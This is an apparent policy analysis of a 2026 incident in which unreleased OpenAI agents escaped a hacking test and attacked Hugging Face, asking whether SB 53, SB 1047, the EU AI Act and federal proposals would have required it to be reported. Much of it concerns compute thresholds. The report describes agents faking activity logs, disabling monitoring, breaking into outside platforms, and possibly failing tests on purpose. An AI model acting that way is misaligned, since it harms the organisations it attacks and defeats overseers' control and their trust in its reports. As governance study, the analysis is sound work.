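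Around 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving notes for one another, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. According to the state's later lawsuit, the attack lasted about two and a half days.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. A day earlier, it had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins soon afterwards. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website. By November, the governor's office had counted dozens of cases in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

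At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He seems to have meant that the incident was not serious enough, since the office later explained that the law does not require every cybersecurity incident at an AI company to be reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, used the word differently at the same hearing when she said it was "no secret" that none of the leading companies met the thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local took her to mean a level of threat, but a company can hardly "meet" one, so she may have meant the compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

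### The incidents a company must report

The statute, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident".

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or their alteration or theft, causing death or injury | Does not qualify |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) | Does not qualify |
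| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported a death or injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

The last category has an exception, but only for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. A company that tests whether a model will disable its monitor need not report that the model did so, but the exception doesn't apply if the model disables the monitor during a mathematics test. OpenAI's test measured hacking, so the exception probably doesn't cover agents that deceived OpenAI during it, although KQED and Mission Local both treat the exception as excluding the test.

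The evaluator METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is some evidence of deception. The law also requires "materially increased catastrophic risk". It counts an unsupervised cyberattack or evasion of the developer's control as a catastrophic danger only where it could do harm on the scale given in the table. OpenAI could argue that copying test answers came nowhere near that scale. The state could answer that agents able to hide their activity and attack one company are more likely to do something far worse later. Snow's testimony suggests that his office did not take that view.

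A later disclosure might fit the category better because it involved agents doing ordinary work rather than being evaluated. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Whether the law required a report would still depend on whether the agents had deceived the company, how much danger they had shown, and whether they ran on a frontier model.

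SB 53 also requires a large developer's safety framework to cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. But the company's regular risk summaries to the state need not describe a particular escape.

Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report the attack, the public might not have learned of it from the report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. OpenAI's public announcement came five days after Hugging Face's, well within the 15 days SB 53 allows for a report. A duty to report could add more in a case like the German website's, where almost four months passed before the public heard about the incident.

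### How much the compute threshold explains

All four categories cover only frontier models, and reporting incidents with smaller models is voluntary. If both of OpenAI's models were below the threshold, SB 53 would not have required a report of the attack even if it had killed people.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 was 6.6 × 10^25 operations, and it expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. GPT-5.6 Sol came between the two, so it could be on either side of the threshold. McCandlish says most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold, so it may matter more for Anthropic's break-ins. But outsiders can't tell whether the models that broke into other companies' systems were among them.

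It is also unclear whether SB 53 covers an unreleased model that is still in training. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the model escapes after 8 × 10^25. Read literally, the definition doesn't cover it yet. But the law's definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests that unfinished models count. Lawmakers probably meant to include them, but a company facing a penalty could dispute that.

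Changing only the threshold or only the list of reportable incidents would not have guaranteed a report. If California had lowered the threshold to 10^25 and kept the list, the attack would still have fallen outside three of the four categories, and the state could have required a report only by accepting the argument about deception. If it had kept the threshold and added break-ins at other companies to the list, OpenAI would have had to report only if at least one of the models had passed 10^26. With both changes, the law would have required a report, assuming the models were above the lower threshold.

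McCandlish said in December that the review California published in November, the Government Operations Agency's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations. That may be right about Anthropic's break-ins, where McCandlish is in a position to know the figures, but it explains the Hugging Face attack less well, given what the state's emergency office said about it. The main proposals in the governor's announcement of the review include wider incident reporting but no new compute figure. They also include baseline standards for all AI developers, which would make the figure matter less.

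The California Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 in September 2025 listed excluding models below the compute threshold among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The whistleblower provisions still apply to models of any size if the employer is a frontier developer. A safety employee who reasonably believes that a small model creates a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk can therefore report it to the Attorney General and is legally protected from retaliation, but the company has no duty to report an incident involving the same model.

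Members of the public can also submit reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers, but it need not review those from the public.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text supports him on unreleased models. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required a safety protocol and shutdown capability before training began, so OpenAI could not have avoided those duties by arguing that a model was still in testing.

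But the vetoed bill, SB 1047, started at 10^26 operations, like SB 53, and at Clark's price its $100 million cost test raised the effective threshold to about 1.45 × 10^26. According to the text in AGORA's database, these original figures would still have applied in July 2026 unless the state had already changed them by regulation. At that price, a model trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier model under SB 53 but not a covered model under SB 1047. SB 1047 would therefore probably have covered fewer newly trained models that summer than SB 53.

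The bill also exempted use solely for training or reasonable evaluation from its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Legislature's digest. OpenAI would presumably have called its hacking test a reasonable evaluation, but the state could have disputed that because the company had removed the safety filters and the test environment failed to contain the models.

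So Wiener's claim holds only if at least one of the models was a covered model, and no published figure shows that one was. A former OpenAI employee argued more cautiously to Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the state could have started setting up the bill's mandatory yearly audits.

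Legally mandated audits might have given outsiders more freedom to investigate the attack. OpenAI chose to admit METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, but limited their investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. An annual audit could still have missed a fault in one test environment.

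### The state's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those older laws have no compute threshold or list of AI incidents, so the state can use them however large OpenAI's models are. Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas a violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of at most $1 million.

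The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous, and misled the public with assurances about strict control. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so poor monitoring delays the deadline.

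OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI company had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July and to its stronger safeguards.

### What OpenAI and the state want to change

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August, eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive said companies should have to disclose such attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI now wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined those incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its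 confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

That would fit the Hugging Face attack, provided the models were frontier models. It might not fit the others, because a model can escape and post to GitHub without exposing anyone's secrets, and agents can take over a website without reading confidential data. The proposal, as reported, would also keep the focus on frontier models, so a company still would not have to report a break-in by a model trained with less than 10^26 operations.

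The request came in the last days of the legislative session. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on incident reporting, independent verification and emergency shutdown, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results on 18 November. The review, on which four outside experts advised, proposes that the state set standards itself, require independent testing throughout training and use, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

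| | SB 53 now | OpenAI's request | State's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incidents | Four kinds, three of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | Adds conduct that could breach another organisation's security and confidentiality | Wider reporting |
| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Frontier models, including during training and evaluation | Baseline standards for all AI developers |
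| Deadline for reports | 15 days | No change reported | 48 hours |

The reporting proposals address the Hugging Face attack most directly. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a story from the news service CalMatters, reports that under the review, the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that auditors would not need to win work from the companies they examine. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection.

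The state has not decided which developers the new rules would cover. The governor's announcement refers to all AI developers, while CalMatters reports that developers of large AI systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats which companies to cover as one of the main design decisions California still has to make. It also argues that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

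New legislation will take time. Lawmakers can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers. A California law usually takes effect the January after it passes (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so a bill passed in 2027 would usually take effect in 2028, though lawmakers could bring it into force sooner with a two-thirds vote.

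## Do several laws give more protection if they share one trigger?

From January 2027, a company that trains a very large model will face safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and in the EU if it sells the model there. More laws may follow. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, notes that a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would add a federal definition, and CSIS reports that a Massachusetts bill copies California's criteria. Several laws protect people better than one if a model that one law misses is likely to be covered by another, but laws that all select models by training compute tend to miss the same models.

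### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they depend on the same thing. Three backup pumps protect a power station well if they break down for unrelated reasons, but not if they all get their power from one cable.

Suppose that three laws each use a filter that misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, the share that escapes all three is:

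0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Suppose three laws each miss 200 of 1,000 dangerous models. If their misses are independent, only 8 models would be missed by all three. If the laws use the same test, they all miss the same 200, and the second and third laws catch no additional models.

Even a small overlap does a lot of damage. Suppose only a tenth of each filter's misses (2% of all dangerous models) have a shared cause, and the other 18% are independent:

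0.02 + 0.18^3 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

That is more than three times the 0.8% for independent filters, and most of it comes from the shared cause, so a fourth law with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

### Two thresholds on one scale

The EU's threshold is 10^25 training operations and the states' is 10^26, so any model above the states' threshold is also above the EU's. None of these laws presumes that a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 operations is dangerous enough for the heavier duties. Between 10^25 and 10^26, only the EU's law applies, and only if the company places the model on the EU market.

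Suppose 100 dangerous models are on sale in both the EU and the United States. Of these, 20 were trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, 30 with between 10^25 and 10^26, and 50 with more than 10^26.

| Laws in force | Dangerous models missed | Missed if the filters were independent |
|---|---|---|
| California only | 50 | 50 |
| California, New York and Illinois | 50 | 12.5 |
| EU only | 20 | 20 |
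| All four | 20 | 2.5 |

The four laws together miss exactly as many models as the EU's law alone. Among models that aren't on the EU market, the three state laws together miss as many as California's alone.

The middle group, between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, is large. According to CSIS, in May 2026 Epoch AI was tracking around fifteen models in that range and three above it. One of the three was GPT-4.5, which Epoch has elsewhere put at only 6.4 × 10^25, so the top group may be smaller. If McCandlish is right, most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year are also below 10^26.

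The EU's coverage is less certain for unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and that the case raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, an unreleased model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under none of the four laws, even if it hacked a European company.

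### What an additional law still adds

A shared threshold doesn't make the additional laws useless, because choosing which models to regulate is only part of the work. Somebody also has to notice when a company breaks the rules. Suppose that three laws share a threshold that misses 20% of dangerous models, and that each regulator overlooks half of the problems with the models it does cover:

one law: 20% + 80% × 0.5 = 60% missed

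three laws: 20% + 80% × 0.5^3 = 30% missed

Two more regulators halve the total, which is a large improvement. But a hundred regulators could not get it below 20%.

Laws with different duties can help in the same way. California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, while the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their incidents. CSIS also finds that the EU's rules cover more kinds of risk, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, than any of the state laws.

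The calculation assumes that the regulators fail independently, which is doubtful because they all start from what the company tells them. A company that understated its training compute could escape all four laws with the same false figure. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a November open letter from three civil society groups and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the heaviest EU duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

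### Which laws could still catch what the count misses

The table compares the laws against the gaps described in earlier sections. It includes Biden's revoked order because that order had the only separate threshold for biological models.

| Gap | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient models below the threshold | Missed, but the Commission can designate them | Missed | Missed |
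| Compute at run time | Not counted, but test results can support designation | Not counted | Not counted |
| Derivative models | Compute behind reused parameters counts, a teacher model's training doesn't; designation possible | Fine-tuning adds to the total in California and New York, a teacher model's training doesn't | No specific rule |
| Agent software | Not counted, but autonomy and tools can support designation | Not counted | Not counted |
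| Specialised biological models | Excluded, and designation can't reach them | Excluded | Reports required above 10^23 operations |
| Way to change the definition | Delegated act by the Commission | In California, yearly recommendations and then a new law; in New York, possibly the regulator's rules | Commerce Department |

The EU has a second way to catch a model in four of the five gaps, and each time it is designation by the Commission. If the Commission doesn't designate models, all four gaps stay open, so designation is itself a possible common cause of failure.

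The state column is uniform partly because New York's legislators replaced their own definition with California's. CSIS attributes the wider resemblance to the small group of people who advised on all these texts. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the code and the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned. A few large AI companies also lobbied on nearly every text. Relying on the same advisers may be the most sensible way to draft technical laws, but it means the four laws aren't independent judgements that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right threshold.

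Michigan's H.B. 4668, which is still a bill, has a different trigger: it would cover a developer that has spent over $5 million on compute for one model and over $100 million on compute for its models in the past 12 months. At Clark's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the bill could cover an efficient model below both existing thresholds if its developer spent enough overall. CSIS thinks legislators may drop this provision, as New York's legislators dropped their clause on cheap models.

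### Has the EU used designation?

The European Commission does not appear to have designated any model so far, and its public accounts of enforcement describe other tools. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls compliance dialogues (technical discussions with providers) its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. Since August, it has also sent formal requests for information.

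The panel of scientists that can alert the Commission to a dangerous model is also new. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its members were appointed in June 2026, two years after the EU adopted the Act. They have contributed questions to the information requests about the break-ins. On 23 November they were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, hacking, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no alert.

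In *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February on an internal document in which the Commission moved secondary legislation on the designation criteria down its list of priorities. LexisNexis adds, in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), that it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting the criteria in 2026. The Commission can already designate models under the criteria in Annex XIII, but the delay leaves companies and officials with less guidance on when a small model qualifies.

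GLM-5.2 would be a natural first case because it did well in the British and American hacking tests and its pre-training took less compute than the EU threshold. The European Commission may be examining it privately, since it need not announce an inquiry. A designation would be harder to keep secret, because the Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

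### How long an update takes

The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, through the delegated act mentioned in the table, but it had not done so by late July 2026. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states that September on updating the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the year's priorities. In April tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months, but the Commission still had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

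Most of the proposed changes were also increases. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, the EU would no longer presume that the fifteen or so models between 10^25 and 10^26 pose systemic risk. In the illustration above, the number of dangerous models that all four laws miss would rise from 20 to 50. Anthropic, however, wants the American threshold lowered to 10^25, the EU's current level.

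*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the legal research institute LawAI, suggests that a legislature write a general definition into the statute and let an agency maintain a more detailed one, which the agency can update faster. The EU's arrangement is close to this, but a year of discussion produced no new threshold. Besides having the power to update the definition, the agency has to want the change and agree on its direction.

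California will be slower. A bill based on its Department of Technology's first recommendations would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls about 12-fold over those 27 months:

10^26 ÷ 3^2.25 ≈ 8.4 × 10^24

By then, training a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in September 2025 would take fewer operations than the EU's threshold. At Ho's rate of a tenfold drop each year, it would take about 6 × 10^23.

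### The reward for staying just below

A sharp threshold gives a company a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers worry about this "regulatory cliff", and that companies might also arrange their business to stay under the $500 million revenue test. Avoiding the revenue test would be hard under SB 53, which adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

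Heim and Koessler argued that a company can't cut its training compute without getting a worse model. That is a strong argument for a company that would have to cut its compute by half, but a weak one near the threshold. Take a developer that planned a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations and cuts it to 9.9 × 10^25. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, the round figure used earlier, the smaller run's loss is:

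(1.05 ÷ 0.99)^0.05 ≈ 1.003 times as high

No customer would notice a difference of 0.3%. The shared threshold makes the saving larger because stopping training below it exempts the model from three state laws at once. If the laws had different triggers, the company would have to avoid each one separately.

A large company that has already trained one model above 10^26 needs a published safety framework in any case, so keeping its next model below that threshold spares it only the duties tied to that model, such as its transparency report and incident reports. The incentive to stay below the threshold is therefore strongest for a company about to train its first covered model. The EU threshold is less rigid because a provider just above 10^25 can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model just below it. However, a company that has never seen a designation may not take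 that possibility seriously.

No public evidence shows that any company has sized a training run to stay under a legal threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a Washington University Law Review article, comes closest. It states that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 on just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars, but presents this as a sign of falling costs, not evasion. The figures also don't quite match, since $40 million would buy about 5.8 × 10^25 operations at Clark's price. Anthropic itself said only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model.

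The timing is also evidence against evasion in that case. When the model came out in February 2025, no American law or order with a 10^26 threshold was in force. While the model was in training, crossing the threshold could at most have required its developer to send reports to the federal government.

If companies were evading a threshold, many models would fall just below it and few just above it. Outsiders couldn't see this pattern because their estimates of training compute are too imprecise. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that it put at 9.5 × 10^25 could easily be at 4.3 × 10^25 or 2.1 × 10^26. The known models below the European threshold aren't especially close to it, at about 4 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2. Their developers also have much smaller compute budgets than the American companies,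 which is enough to explain the smaller runs. Only people who can see a company's internal plans, such as an official with access to them, could tell whether it stayed below a threshold on purpose.

A developer very close to a threshold could interpret the counting rules in its favour instead of training less. Doing so would be easier and leave even less evidence.

### The case for one trigger

If several laws share a trigger, a developer can log its chips' running time or count its training tokens once and learn early which laws will apply. If each state used its own test of dangerous abilities, a company might have to run several sets of evaluations and could get contradictory results. Brookings expects companies to keep one set of safety practices for the whole country, which would in effect make California's law, SB 53, a national standard. SB 53 also lets a company rely on its compliance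 with a comparable federal standard instead of filing everything twice.

Sharing a trigger saves developers less work than it could because the laws use the same unit but count compute differently. The EU includes compute used to generate synthetic data, and California's text doesn't mention it, so a developer near either threshold has to calculate its total both ways.

Companies most readily defend a fixed threshold on grounds of legal certainty, and the argument has merit. LawAI, which calls compute an excellent initial filter, says a good definition should follow risk, resist circumvention, be clear and be flexible. A fixed number does best on clarity but is weak on the other three, and raising or lowering it to follow risk more closely makes the rule somewhat less clear. Bertuzzi described the EU's delayed update as a test of this conflict.

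Regulators can also check one another's work. Because the thresholds are on one scale, every model above 10^26 on the EU market should be on the Commission's list of models with systemic risk unless its provider successfully contested the presumption. If California received a transparency report for a model missing from that list, any Californian or European official who saw it would have reason to ask why. If the triggers were unrelated, a model could properly fall under only one law, so its absence from the list would not be evidence of a mistake.

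The strongest argument for sharing comes from harmless models. Different filters catch more dangerous models, but they also raise more false alarms. Suppose that each of three filters wrongly selects 5% of harmless models. With a shared test, the total stays at 5%. With independent ones it is:

1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 0.143, or 14.3%

Out of 1,000 harmless models, 143 would face duties under at least one law instead of 50. Those duties could be a serious expense for a university or a start-up, and regulators with few staff would have more harmless models to check. How much this matters depends on which duties the filter triggers. A short notice to a regulator takes little work to send by mistake, but a yearly independent audit is expensive.

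## What could replace or supplement a fixed compute line?

The simplest reform would keep training compute as the measure and change the threshold. Anthropic wants federal law to start at 10^25 operations, as EU law does, while the main bill in Congress starts at 10^26. Other reformers would cover models based on their capabilities, or companies based on their spending.

### The federal dispute over 10^25

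When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" and warned that some powerful models might fall below it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, combined with a test of company size. The rules would cover a company that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

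In October, Politico published a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November, after Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, which Sacks put at 10^27 FLOPs, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

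A run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million at Clark's price, which many start-ups could afford. But Sacks's hundredfold gap between the proposed threshold and the leading models doesn't hold for all of them. McCandlish disclosed four days later that most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations. If so, they are less than ten times above the threshold.

Whether the draft would burden start-ups depends on whether it includes the size test. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called it a translation of those ideas into legislative language. If the bill includes the size test, a start-up that spends $7 million on a training run is far below both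 limits. Sacks would still have a point about the long run, because AI budgets are growing much faster than prices and more companies will pass $1 billion. If the bill omits the test, his objection is correct today.

Sacks and Amodei don't seem far apart on the principle of sparing smaller companies. Sacks conceded that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Amodei had said in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller competitors, and pointed to exemptions based on revenue or spending, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

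The competing bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties as the company gets bigger. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed outside verifier.

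Under the bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill lists advances in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to consider, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, so the Under Secretary could respond to them only by leaving it unchanged. Reviews would take place at least every two years, and in two years the compute needed for a given ability would fall about ninefold even at the cautious rate.

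The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what this clause targets. A federal threshold that regulators can only raise would then replace state thresholds that legislators can raise or lower.

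The two proposals also define reportable incidents differently. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model, while Anthropic's framework keeps California's condition that somebody died or was injured. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would therefore have had to report the Hugging Face attack if at least one of its models was above 10^26. Anthropic's lower threshold would be more likely to cover the models, but the attack would not have counted as a loss of control because nobody reported an injury.

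Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover the models between the two existing thresholds. It would still miss Kimi K2.5, and it would miss GLM-5.2 unless post-training took that model past 10^25. Better algorithms would probably cancel the improvement within one or two years.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Lawmakers could avoid repeated amendments by tying the threshold to something that changes with the technology. For example, according to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an earlier version of California's SB 1047 also covered models trained with less than 10^26 operations if they were expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than that. This was meant to account for better algorithms. The version that Governor Newsom vetoed used only operations and cost.

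That clause would have been hard to apply. When the Legislature was considering the bill, no known model had been trained with 10^26 operations, so a developer would have had to compare its model with one that didn't exist. A legislature could now write a similar clause that names a comparison model and specific tests, but the trigger would then be a test score.

A second method is to set the threshold in effective compute, by writing an assumed rate of algorithmic progress into the law. The number would fall on a published schedule, which gives companies the certainty they want. The difficulty is choosing the rate. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so after two years a threshold that started at 10^26 should be somewhere between:

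10^26 ÷ 2^2 = 2.5 × 10^25

10^26 ÷ 50^2 = 4 × 10^22

The second figure is below even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. Lowering the threshold on a schedule, at the cautious threefold rate, would probably still be better than keeping it fixed, since the most likely error is to lower it too slowly, and a fixed threshold doesn't fall at all.

A third method is to set the threshold as a share of the largest training run. If the share were a tenth and the largest run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, and GPT-5 would be just above it by Epoch's estimate. This keeps the number of regulated models small, but a model that can help somebody make a pathogen doesn't become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one. One company could also raise the threshold for everybody with a single run, and the regulator would need to know the size of the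 largest run, which companies seldom publish.

The Trump administration's voluntary arrangement for early access to models also uses a relative standard, with no numerical threshold. According to the Center for American Progress, the arrangement's "covered frontier models" are general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. The EU defines high-impact capabilities similarly but adds a compute figure as evidence. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders can't check how officials decide that one model matches another.

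### Counting run-time compute

Adding run-time operations to a model's training total would change almost nothing, since even a very long hacking run takes less than a millionth of the compute of pre-training. Regulators could instead count the run-time compute of a whole service. Suppose a rule applied to any service that used 10^25 operations a month, and the model had 40 billion active parameters, like GLM-5:

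10^25 ÷ (2 × 40 × 10^9) = 1.25 × 10^14 tokens

That is 125 trillion tokens a month, or 2.5 million hacking runs of 50 million tokens each. The rule would select the most popular chatbots but miss an attacker who makes a few hundred such runs with a downloaded model, the case that worried Ord.

Counting run-time compute might still help identify unusually large operations, such as one customer running thousands of agents. Only the cloud company and the customer would have the figures, so the duty to report them would have to fall on cloud companies. CSIS notes that the vetoed SB 1047 placed obligations on compute providers, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers. For judging a single model, run-time compute is more useful as a test condition, as Ord and Caparelli Piochi suggest. A regulator would need to know how many tokens the testers allowed before relying on a low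 score.

### Triggers based on tests

A law could apply to any model that reaches a stated level of ability, such as completing a given share of expert hacking tasks. This trigger closes more of the gaps than any other option because it applies whether the ability came from better algorithms, distillation, longer reasoning or agent software. Anthropic's framework mentions it as a later step, once the compute needed to train a dangerous model has fallen.

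A law that used a capability test would have to specify the test in some detail. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% or 57% on the same command-line tasks, depending on its agent software, so under a 40% threshold, the choice of software would decide whether the law applied. A reasonable rule would take the best result from several kinds of agent software with a generous token budget. Even then, a developer could train its model to fail the test on purpose.

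The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license verifiers to run the tests. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the industry and submit their benchmarks and methods for approval, and they would lose their licences if the technology made their methods obsolete. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, by contrast, evaluators could certify themselves, according to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim adds that the draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

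The draft is weaker here than Anthropic's own framework, which suggests that an agency rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Cimino wanted to make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators.

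OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, also from June, has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposal describes how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it describes the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the institutions that would do the assessing.

All these plans test companies that the law already covers, and the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework decide which companies those are partly by training compute. A trigger based on tests can replace the compute threshold only if somebody tests the models below it. For open-weight models this is practical today, because officials can download them without the developer's consent, as the British and American testers could with GLM-5.2. The computing costs would be modest. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10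 on average, so ten attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $7,000:

70 × 10 × $10 = $7,000

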